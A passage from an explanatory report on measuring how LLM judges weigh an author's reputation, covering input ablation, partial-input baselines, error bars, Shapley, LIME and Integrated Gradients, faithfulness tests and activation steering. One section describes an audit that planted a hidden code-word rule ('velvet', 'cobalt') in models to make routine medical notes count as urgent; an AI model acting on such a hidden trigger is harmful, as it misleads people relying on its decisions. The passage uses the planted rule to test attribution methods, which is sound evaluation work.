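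Even with full access, researchers would still have to separate conduct from commentary. The sentence "the corrupt minister took a bribe" both reports an act and condemns it, so an influence score for the article cannot separate the effect of the report from the effect of the condemnation. A researcher could separate them by inventing a minister, writing two sets of articles that report the same acts, one in neutral language and one in hostile language, and training a separate copy of a model on each. Any difference in how the two copies described the minister would come from the commentary. Comparing the neutral copy with a third, trained on neutral articles in which the minister took no bribe, would measure the effect of his conduct.

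## Removing and replacing parts of the input: a worked example

*Input ablation* means removing or replacing part of a model's input to see how the output changes. Examples include deleting a byline and scoring a paper from its abstract alone. Anyone who uses an LLM judge can do this, while few people can retrain a model to find out where its judgements came from.

Suppose an LLM judge scores a short essay from 0 to 10 for its reasoning and writing. The essay argues from published figures that a city should keep its small libraries open. It appears below a byline, "By Robert Hale", and one sentence: "The author of this essay resigned from a newspaper in 2021 after inventing quotations." Suppose also that Hale is a well-known columnist and that the judge learned about his disgrace in training. Hale, the essay and all the scores in this example are invented. Each score for a single essay is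 the average of 20 runs.

### Changing one part at a time

| Input | Score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Byline, scandal sentence and essay | 7.0 | Starting point |
| Byline deleted | 7.0 | Does the name matter when the scandal sentence is there? |
| Byline replaced with a neutral name | 7.0 | Does it matter that the name is Hale's? |
| Scandal sentence deleted | 7.0 | Does the sentence add anything to the name? |
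| Byline without the essay | 4.0 | What does the judge expect from Hale? |
| Essay without the byline or the sentence | 7.8 | What does the judge give the text when nothing states its source? |
| Weaker essay, same byline and sentence | 3.5 | Does the score depend on the essay? |

The essay scores 0.8 points higher when the byline and the sentence are both missing. Either cue alone is enough to cause the whole penalty, so the penalty remains when only one is removed. A tester who tried only the first three changes would wrongly conclude that Hale's reputation made no difference.

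The simplest measure of a part's importance, *leave-one-out*, cannot detect this kind of backup:

Importance of a part = score with everything − score without that part

The result is 7.0 − 7.0 = 0 for both the byline and the sentence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes the same problem in medical triage, where either of two warning signs may be enough to make a case urgent. The remedy is to remove the cues together as well as separately. This is easy with two cues, which have four combinations, but ten cues have 1,024. Methods such as Shapley values, covered in the next section, divide the credit among many parts.

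Another problem with the neutral name is that the scandal sentence refers to "the author of this essay", so the scandal is now attached to the new name. To make the source neutral, the tester has to change that sentence too. Even then, the judge may still identify Hale from the writing.

### Where partial-input tests came from

Giving the judge a byline without an essay is a partial-input test. Such tests became well known in 2018 through work on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a system should label "There are animals outdoors" as following from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" as contradicting it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neither.

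Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to choose the answer from only the second sentence of each pair. It was right for 67 percent of the pairs in SNLI, a large standard collection, where always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34 percent. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for always choosing the most common answer.

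The classifier could do this because the paid workers who saw the first sentence and made up the others fell into habits. They often produced a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "no", or by mentioning a cat when the first sentence described a dog. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test at about the same time in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), and did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten collections. Text written by language models has the same weakness, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

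Gururangan and colleagues concluded that full systems, which are given both sentences, also rely heavily on these clues. One such system was right on 93 percent of the pairs that the simple classifier had solved and 73 percent of the rest. But the pairs without obvious clues might be harder even for a system that uses both sentences properly.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the full systems more directly by keeping the second sentence fixed and editing the first so that the right answer changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a sentence that puts her in a lush green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara. On the edited SNLI pairs, a model trained on both sentences gave the new right answer 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six kinds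 of change. For the sixth, from "could be true or false" to "follows", it did so only 42 percent of the time. The model therefore used the first sentence in most cases, even though it could often have guessed without it.

A failed partial-input test is not conclusive either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built pairs of sentences in which each sentence contained a code word and only the two words together revealed the answer. A classifier given one sentence could do no better than chance, but one given both could get every answer right without understanding either. Hale's judge might similarly mark him down only when an essay contains quotations, because he has invented quotations in the past. Testing the judge with only the byline or only the essay would not reveal this.

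### What the byline without the essay can show

The 2018 researchers trained a new classifier on the fragments, but a tester who gives an LLM judge only Hale's byline uses the same judge as before, which makes the result harder to interpret. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model's answer to a fragment may reflect how it interprets that part, or may just be a reaction to a strange input. The 4.0 for Hale's byline could be the judge's estimate of his usual standard, or the score it gives any author whose essay is missing. Repeating the test with several other bylines would help separate these explanations.

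Elazar and colleagues suggest replacing the missing part with the corresponding part of another example. The input then keeps its usual form, and a model that is attentive to the replaced part should usually change its answer. They found that models' use of both parts varied from one collection to another. GPT-3 became less attentive when the prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved, so higher accuracy does not prove that a model is more attentive.

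The last row of the table shows the equivalent test for Hale, in which a different essay appears under his byline. The score falls from 7.0 to 3.5, so the judge clearly uses the essay when it is given one, whatever the 4.0 means.

### A strong and a weak essay under two reputations

The tester needs to pair each essay with each reputation to measure the effects of content and reputation together. Because the byline and the scandal sentence reinforce each other, the tester changes both at the same time. The second version names an admired columnist and says the author won a national prize in 2021.

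| | Admired name | Disgraced name | Cost of the disgraced name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong essay | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Weak essay | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Gain from the stronger essay | 1.5 | 3.5 | |

The content effect is (1.5 + 3.5) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points, and the reputation effect is (1.0 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 2.0 points. The *interaction* measures how much the effect of reputation depends on the essay. It is the difference between the reputation effects for the two essays, 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 points, and it equals the average reputation effect here only by coincidence.

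A tester who used only the strong essay would report that the disgraced name lowers the score by one point, although it lowers the weak essay's score by three. The error could be worse if the score leads to a decision, such as a magazine publishing anything that scores at least 6. The strong essay passes under both names, so reputation appears to have no practical effect, even though the weak essay passes under the admired name and fails under the disgraced one.

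The interaction also bears on whether the judge is using reputation sensibly. In the weighted average from the start of this report, an author's record shifts the estimate by the same amount for a good essay and a bad one, as long as the judge can read both equally well. That doesn't explain a penalty three times as large for the weak essay. The weak essay could be much harder to assess, perhaps because it is confusing, which would give the judge reason to rely more on the record. Alternatively, the judge may excuse faults in an admired writer's essay but treat the same faults as confirmation of a disgraced writer's reputation. Testing a clearly written weak essay with obvious mistakes would help to distinguish these explanations.

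The table doesn't show whether an admired source raises scores or a disgraced one lowers them. The strong essay scored 7.8 without any source, so the disgraced source lowered its score by 0.8 points, while the admired source raised it by only 0.2. The weak essay also needs to be scored without a source to separate the two effects.

The tester also needs to know that the weak essay is weaker. The tester can make it from the strong essay by removing evidence and adding a contradiction, while keeping the topic and length the same. Guerra and colleagues checked their judges with factual answers they knew to be right or wrong. The right answers scored 1.59 points higher on average on a five-point scale, and 3.30 points higher when the judges could see the correct answer. A small content effect may therefore mean that the judge lacks the information to recognise the fault.

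### Unnatural inputs and loaded names

Removing words can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 78 to 91 percent. People could no longer answer most of the shortened questions. So if a judge's score stays the same after a deletion, that is weak evidence that the remaining text supports the score.

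Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on chance details of its training, such as its random initial weights. To address this, they trained models on texts with most of the words missing, which lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average. Users of a commercial judge cannot train it this way, but they can choose edits that keep the text natural.

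Essays often appear without a byline, so deleting Hale's is a mild change if the tester removes the whole line and not just the name. Replacing the name with a placeholder may look stranger than leaving nothing. The byline without the essay is the least natural input in the example, because the judge has instructions to score an essay that isn't there. If it sometimes replies that the essay is missing, the tester should count those replies and not require a score.

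A neutral name keeps the input natural but brings its own associations. Suppose the tester removes the scandal sentence and replaces Hale's name with five ordinary names in turn, and the strong essay scores 7.2, 7.6, 7.8, 8.0 and 8.4. With Hale's name, the essay scores 0.2 points lower than with the first name, 1.4 lower than with the last, and 0.8 lower than the five-name average of 7.8. Using several names also shows how much the result depends on the choice of name.

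The wording of the scandal sentence could also affect the score, apart from the facts it reports. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in job, loan and university applications. They signalled gender in several ways, including pronouns, first names and explicit descriptions. A language model then checked whether each kind of edit changed anything besides the intended attribute, and this check removed 42 percent of the candidate attributes. For Hale, the tester could write several versions of the sentence and have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test look for unintended differences.

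### Separating an effect from chance

A judge's scores can vary a lot from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model tests, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Suppose single scores for Hale's essay have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the tester ran the judge once with the source information and once without, the two scores would differ by at least 0.8 points about a third of the time, even if the information had no effect.

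Averaging 20 runs of each version reduces this noise. The *standard error*, the typical error in the difference between the averages, is then 0.6 × √(2 ÷ 20) = 0.19 points. A 95 percent *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimated penalty of 0.8 has an interval of about 0.4 to 1.2. The estimated effect of deleting only the byline is zero, with an interval of about −0.4 to 0.4, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

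These intervals apply only to this essay. The model might respond differently to another essay, and more runs on this one won't show whether it does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs *prediction noise* and the variation due to the choice of test items *data noise*. A claim about essays in general has to account for both.

The best way to compare two versions is in pairs. For each essay, the tester subtracts the average score under the disgraced name from the average under the admired name, and then analyses these differences:

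Standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of essays)

Suppose 36 essays of mixed quality are each scored under both names, and the paired scores differ by 2.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2, and the 95% interval is about 1.6 to 2.4. If the tester instead treated the scores as two independent groups, each with a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error would be 0.47 and the interval 1.1 to 2.9. Pairing helps because a good essay tends to score well under both names, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that shared quality. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two sets of scores cover the same items.

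Repeating each run helps up to a point. In the example, if the true effect of reputation varies between essays with a variance of 1.4 and each single score has a variance of 0.36, the variance of the measured differences is:

1.4 + (2 × 0.36 ÷ runs per version)

With 36 essays, the standard error is 0.24 with one run per version, 0.21 with five and 0.20 with 20. Using the same number of runs as in the 20-run case, but on 144 essays with five runs per version, would reduce it to 0.10. More repeats are worthwhile when most of the noise comes from variation between runs, as Wang found is typical when comparing models on standard tests. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

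The tester should first average the runs for each essay, as in the calculation above, or use a method designed for grouped data. Treating 36 essays with 20 runs each as 720 independent results is a common mistake, because runs of the same essay share its peculiarities, as do different versions of it. Miller found that allowing for related items tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the judge's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this can change the average score as well as the spread. In one of his examples, a model's expected score rises from 67 to 75 percent when the temperature drops to zero.

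The tester can check the whole procedure with a *null test*, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). For Hale, the tester runs the same input twice, treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different versions, and analyses them as usual. If this often produces a "significant" difference, the calculated standard errors are too small.

Some judges return a decision instead of a score. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each of 100 essays under both names and makes the same decision on 80. Of the other 20, it accepts 15 only under the admired name and 5 only under the disgraced one. *McNemar's test* uses only these 20. If the names made no difference, the 20 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 percent of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues used this test on 2,500 loan applications.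 When they varied the applicant's stated religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the others.

A 4 percent result passes the usual 5 percent threshold, but it is weaker evidence if the tester has tried many names and wordings. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The result for the 100 essays would not pass this stricter threshold.

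The correction also makes small real effects easier to miss, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated their loan experiment five times on one model, they found an effect of gender every time and an effect of English proficiency four times. A tester can partly reduce this problem by choosing one main comparison before looking at any scores, such as how much the disgraced name lowers the average score across all the essays. Results from the other comparisons can then be treated as tentative until they are checked on new essays.

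## Attribution scores: what they say about the same example

Testing Hale's essay by hand was practical because it came with only two reputation cues. A real submission may also include a biography, an email address and hundreds of words of text, any of which might affect the score. *Attribution methods* automate the search by giving each part of the input an *attribution score*, a number meant to show how much that part contributed to the output.

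Here, v(…) is the judge's score when the input contains the strong essay and only the listed cues. The results from the previous section are v(neither) = 7.8, v(byline) = 7.0, v(scandal sentence) = 7.0 and v(both) = 7.0.

### Four ways to divide the credit

Leave-one-out, the method from the previous section, removes one part of the input at a time, so it needs M + 1 versions of an input with M parts. It gave Hale's byline and the scandal sentence a score of 0 each.

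*Shapley values* also take account of combinations. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members, and a family of methods called SHAP applies them to models. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of these changes:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

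The sum covers every set S of parts other than i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Hale's two cues can be added in two orders. Adding the byline first lowers the score from 7.8 to 7.0, while adding it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore (−0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.4, and the scandal sentence gets the same. Together they make −0.8, the whole difference between the essay's score with both cues and its score with neither. This illustrates *completeness*, the property that the scores of all the parts add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of those parts. Leave-one-out is not complete, since its two zeros do not add up to −0.8.

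Exact Shapley values soon become too expensive. If the tester splits the submission into 30 sentences, a byline and the scandal sentence, leave-one-out takes 33 versions and Shapley values take 2³², or more than four billion. *KernelSHAP* estimates them from a sample by fitting a formula that gives each part a fixed number of points. A combination with s of the M parts has this weight in the fit:

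(M − 1) ÷ [ number of combinations with s parts × s × (M − s) ]

With ten parts, each combination of one or nine parts has a weight of 0.1, and each combination of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Delaunay used at most 512 combinations per input in a November 2026 audit of attribution methods.

*LIME* also scores random combinations, but it gives more weight to those that resemble the full input. It then fits a *local surrogate*, a simple formula that imitates the judge near this one input:

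v(z) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if its part is present and 0 if not. The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty for large coefficients, and the coefficients φ₁ to φ_M are the attribution scores. In Hale's case, equal weights and no penalty would give −0.4 for each cue, the same as the Shapley values. But the input with neither cue gets the least weight because it resembles the full input least. As that weight shrinks, both scores move towards zero, because the judge gives 7.0 to every other version.

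*Integrated Gradients* works inside the model. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the method moves these numbers in small steps from a baseline to their actual values. At each step it calculates the gradient, which here means the rate at which the output changes with each input number. For an input number x with baseline b:

Attribution = (x − b) × average gradient on the way from b to x

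Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used 20 steps in their experiments. This takes little compute, but the gradients require the model's weights, so a customer of a closed judge cannot calculate them. The intermediate inputs are also strange, because a point halfway between "Robert Hale" and a blank does not correspond to any text.

| Method | Versions to score, 32 parts | Access | Complete? |
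|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 33 | Scores | No |
| Exact Shapley values | Over 4 billion | Scores | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Usually hundreds | Scores | Yes |
| LIME | Usually hundreds | Scores | Not in general |
| Integrated Gradients | Tens of gradient steps | Weights | Yes, apart from rounding |

If the judge's scores vary from run to run, the tester has to run each combination more than once. With 20 runs each, 512 combinations take 10,240 calls to the judge.

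### Either cue or both

Now suppose a judge decides whether a magazine should publish the essay, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The input can include an admired columnist's byline, a line saying the author won a national prize, or both. One judge outputs 1 if at least one cue is present, and another outputs 1 only if both are.

| Cues in the input | Judge that accepts either cue | Judge that requires both |
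|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Byline | 1 | 0 |
| Praise | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the judge that accepts either cue, leave-one-out gives the byline and the praise a score of 1 − 1 = 0 each. For the judge that requires both, it gives each cue 1 − 0 = 1.

The byline and the praise each have a Shapley value of one half under both judges. With the judge that accepts either cue, the byline contributes 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. With the judge that requires both, it contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. The average is one half in both cases, and the calculation is the same for the praise.

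Integrated Gradients can also fail to distinguish a rule that requires both the byline and the praise from one that accepts either. Let b and p stand for the byline and the praise, each rising from 0 to 1. A smooth version of the first rule is b × p, and a smooth version of the second is b + p − b × p. On a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for b rises from 0 to 1 under the first formula and falls from 1 to 0 under the second, but its average, which is the byline's score, is one half in both cases.

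An editor may want to know whether the essay would still be accepted without the columnist's name. One judge would still accept it and the other would not, but the Shapley values are the same for both, so they cannot answer the question. Leave-one-out answers it by deleting the byline and running the judge again, which gives 0 for the first judge and 1 for the second. The 0 does not mean that the first judge ignores names. That judge rejects the essay when both cues are missing.

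The interaction from the previous section does separate the two judges:

v(both) − v(byline) − v(praise) + v(neither)

It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the judge that accepts either cue and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the judge that needs both. But calculating it requires all four results, and a tester who has those can read the answer from the table.

Delaunay ran this test on real *decision models*, language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Delaunay gave them a hidden instruction to treat a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Because the instruction determined which words mattered, Delaunay could count how many of the top-ranked words were code words. The table covers only the cases in which the models followed the instruction.

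| Planted rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| The rule requires both words | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

KernelSHAP found every planted word, so it is good at showing which words are involved. LIME's failures may come from the weighting described above, since the informative inputs, those missing all the code words, are furthest from the original.

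Delaunay then used interactions between pairs of words to identify the type of rule. This worked in 82 percent of the cases where either of two words was enough, and in 57 percent where any of three was. It missed the others because a probability changes little when it is near 1. In one of the audit's examples, removing one of two warning signs lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. On the *log-odds* scale, which is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), the same change is a large drop, from 4.5 to 2.8. With log-odds, the success rates rose to 100 and 89 percent, although the rate for the rule that requires both words fell from 100 to 92 percent. The effect of a reputation cue can be missed in the same way when a judge already scores an essay near the top of its scale.

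### The same essay with another baseline

The −0.8 that Hale's two cues share is measured against an essay with no stated source. A different baseline can give a very different figure. In the previous section, the strong essay averaged 8.0 under the admired name and 7.0 under the disgraced name, while the weak essay averaged 6.5 and 3.5. We can use the weak essay under the admired name as the baseline and treat the source and the essay as two parts.

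Changing the source before the essay lowers the score from 6.5 to 3.5. Changing it after the essay lowers the score from 8.0 to 7.0. The Shapley value of Hale's source is therefore (−3.0 − 1.0) ÷ 2 = −2.0. The Shapley value of the stronger essay is (1.5 + 3.5) ÷ 2 = 2.5. The two values add up to 0.5, which is the total change in score from 6.5 to 7.0.

So the attributed penalty is 0.8 or 2.0 points for the same essay and the same score of 7.0, and both figures are correct. The first compares Hale with no named author. The second compares him with an admired columnist and averages over a strong and a weak essay. An attribution score is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is reported with it.

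The 2.0 and 2.5 are the reputation effect and the content effect from the previous section, apart from the sign. In a design with two names and two essays, these Shapley values are the same as the average effects, so they don't show the interaction either.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is not limited to special cases. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own.

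Suppose that an author's biography lists ten prizes, the baseline is a biography with none, and the number of prizes doesn't interact with anything else in the input. By completeness and linearity, the attribution must then equal the score with ten prizes minus the score with none. One judge's score rises from 5 to 8 over the first three prizes and then stays level. The attribution is +3, yet deleting one of the ten prizes changes nothing. A second, odder judge gives 8 with no prizes, 6 with five and 8 with ten, changing at a steady rate in between. The attribution is 0, which doesn't show the dip, yet deleting one of the ten prizes lowers the score by 0.4 points.

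The theorem generalises this by showing that for any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution score, some model has both. If a user tries to infer from the score whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the chance of recognising a sensitive model and the chance of recognising an insensitive one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary within a neighbourhood of its present value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks are. If the model is known to be linear, the theorem does not apply and attribution scores are reliable.

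A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks, none of them language models, on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

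They advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. This can take many queries for features with a continuous range. In one of their examples, detecting whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to be right more than 90 percent of the time. A byline is much easier to test. It is either present or absent, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but checking whether the score would change without the name takes only two versions of the input. Running each version 20 times takes 40 calls.

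### Why fame and quality are hard to rank

People often use attribution scores to rank features, for example to claim that a judge relies more on the prose than on the name. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May, show that such a ranking can depend on chance in training when two features are correlated. They list three desirable properties:

- The ranking is faithful, so it follows the attribution scores of the model in question.
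- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

The proof starts with two equally good trained models, one that relies more on feature A and one that relies more on feature B. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say A. A stable ranking must then put A first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on B. The preprint's example is a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 training runs, SHAP may rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

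Writing well helps to make authors famous, and critics write more about famous authors, so a well-known name, skilled prose and a favourable verdict often appear together in training text. A model could learn to predict the verdict from the name, the prose or both, and each might work almost equally well. Two versions of a judge could therefore agree on nearly every published author even if one relied mostly on the name and the other on the prose. They would disagree about a bad essay by a famous writer or a good one by a beginner.

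This application goes beyond what the preprint proves. The theorem applies only if training produces models with opposite rankings. Caraker and colleagues derive this for interchangeable features, but a name and a page of prose are not interchangeable. The theorem also concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, not by their scores for a single essay. Still, a finding that one version of a judge relies mainly on the text is weak evidence about the next version.

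They recommend averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. Users of a commercial judge cannot retrain it, but they can break the correlation in the test material by swapping labels, which puts famous names on weak essays regardless of the training text. The difficulty is in ranking features across possible models, so users can still measure the effect of a name in the judge they have.

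### Faithfulness tests and their results

An attribution is *faithful* to a model if it matches what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Two common tests use the words with the highest attribution scores:

Comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the top words

Sufficiency = output for the full text − output with only the top words

Suppose a judge accepts an essay with probability 0.90. If removing the top-scoring tenth of the words lowers that probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.60. If keeping only those words gives 0.80, sufficiency is the drop of 0.10. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Delaunay averaged both measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

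The figures below are for a decision model with 0.8 billion weights that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Delaunay removed words by either deleting them or replacing them with a mask symbol.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Sufficiency, deletion | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.394 |
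| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.388 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.584 | 0.383 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.598 | 0.402 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.297 | 0.511 |

All the methods did much better than a random order, and the three that use combinations had higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out. According to the audit's text, all three also had better sufficiency, but with deletion only the ordinary KernelSHAP beat leave-one-out on this task. On medical notes, all three did better on both measures. Leave-one-out was best at finding the sentences that contained the real warning signs, with 55 percent of its top words in them, compared with 48 percent for KernelSHAP.

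How words were removed mattered about as much as which method was used. When words were replaced with the mask symbol instead of deleted, KernelSHAP's lead over a random order in comprehensiveness shrank from 0.46 to 0.29. Masking random words did more damage than deleting them, probably because the symbol confused the model. This supports the earlier advice to delete a byline outright.

A harder test uses the model's internal features instead of its words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) examines how GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, represents the sentiment of film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into separate features, and trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from them. They used SHAP to score how important 116 of these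 features were to the classifier. They then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

The rank correlation between the SHAP scores and these shifts was 0.256 for size and −0.054 for direction, the latter no better than chance. The scores therefore weakly indicated which features mattered, but not whether those features pushed the model towards praise or blame. With a more complex classifier, the correlations were 0.279 and −0.157, and the one for direction was again not significant.

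With that classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Methods built on similar assumptions can share the same errors, though, so finding the same cue at the top of all three does not necessarily confirm the result.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP scored a changed feature above an unchanged one in 79 percent of comparisons. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, it did so in 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

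The October study is small, and part of the mismatch comes from its design. SHAP explained the added classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, and the two may use the features differently. The study gives a reason to check SHAP scores before trusting them, but it is a poor basis for estimating how large the errors would be in a current judge.

### Finding candidates for ablation

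The best argument for attribution scores is that they can help a tester find cues to remove. Direct ablation covers only the parts that somebody thought of testing. A tester might remove Hale's byline and the scandal sentence but overlook his old newspaper's web address in a footnote. If the address gets a high attribution score, the tester can delete it, both on its own and together with the other cues, and measure the effect. If the score turns out to be misleading, the tester has only done a few extra runs.

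Missing a real cue is more serious, so a search should use a method that removes combinations of parts. Leave-one-out would miss the footnote for the same reason it misses Hale's byline.

The search time depends on the judge. Delaunay estimates that 512 combinations take 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast decision models, but 4 to 41 minutes on a general model that writes out its answer. With access to the weights, gradient methods can estimate the effects of many changes in a few passes. For a closed judge and two known cues, attribution saves no work, because running each of the four combinations 20 times takes 80 calls and answers the question directly.

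### Training a model to cope with missing words

A different approach is to change the model so that ablation becomes more trustworthy. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations added after training are unreliable because nothing in ordinary training makes them valid. For an attribution to be faithful, they require that its scores predict how an intervention changes the output, and that the altered input be of a kind included in training.

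Their company, Guide Labs, built an 8-billion-weight model called Steerling-8B along these lines. During training, the software replaced a varying share of the words, from none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model learned to restore them. Masked words are therefore familiar input for Steerling-8B, unlike for the models in Delaunay's experiment. A word's attribution is the drop in the output's score when the mask replaces that word. The company reports that the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

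This addresses the problem of strange altered input but not the problem of backup cues. The method still masks one word at a time, so it would presumably give both the byline and the praise a score near 0 if either alone were enough to produce the judgement. A tester could reasonably mask both together, because the model has seen texts with many words missing.

Masking a byline may also affect a model differently from deleting it. A model trained to restore hidden words might infer the masked name from the essay, which a blind test is meant to prevent. An essay without a byline has no hidden name to restore, so the two versions could receive different scores, and the tester would have to decide which one counts as "without the name".

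## Prestige and authority inside an LLM judge

Ablation and most attribution methods treat the judge as a black box that turns text into a score. Anyone who has the model's weights can also inspect and change the calculations in between. This could show whether the judge has an internal signal for a prestigious source, and whether that signal affects the score.

### Activations, directions and steering

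A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The activations change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

A *direction* is a pattern across these numbers that may stand for some property of the text. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (5, 6) for essays with a famous byline and (2, 2) for essays with an unknown one. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a new essay produces the activations (4, 5), its reading along this direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. That is closer to the average reading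 for famous bylines, 7.8, than to the average for unknown ones, 2.8, so along this direction the new essay looks more like one with a famous byline.

The reading may still have no influence on the score. *Steering* tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

New activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added, and a negative α subtracts it. If adding the direction to an essay by an unknown writer raises its score, the direction can influence the judgement. A researcher can also remove the direction by subtracting the whole reading, here 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). If the score then no longer changes with the writer's name, the model was relying on that direction. However, essays by unknown writers have an average reading of 2.8 in this example, so a reading of zero is not neutral.

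A direction found by subtraction can mix several properties. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is an additional network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on:

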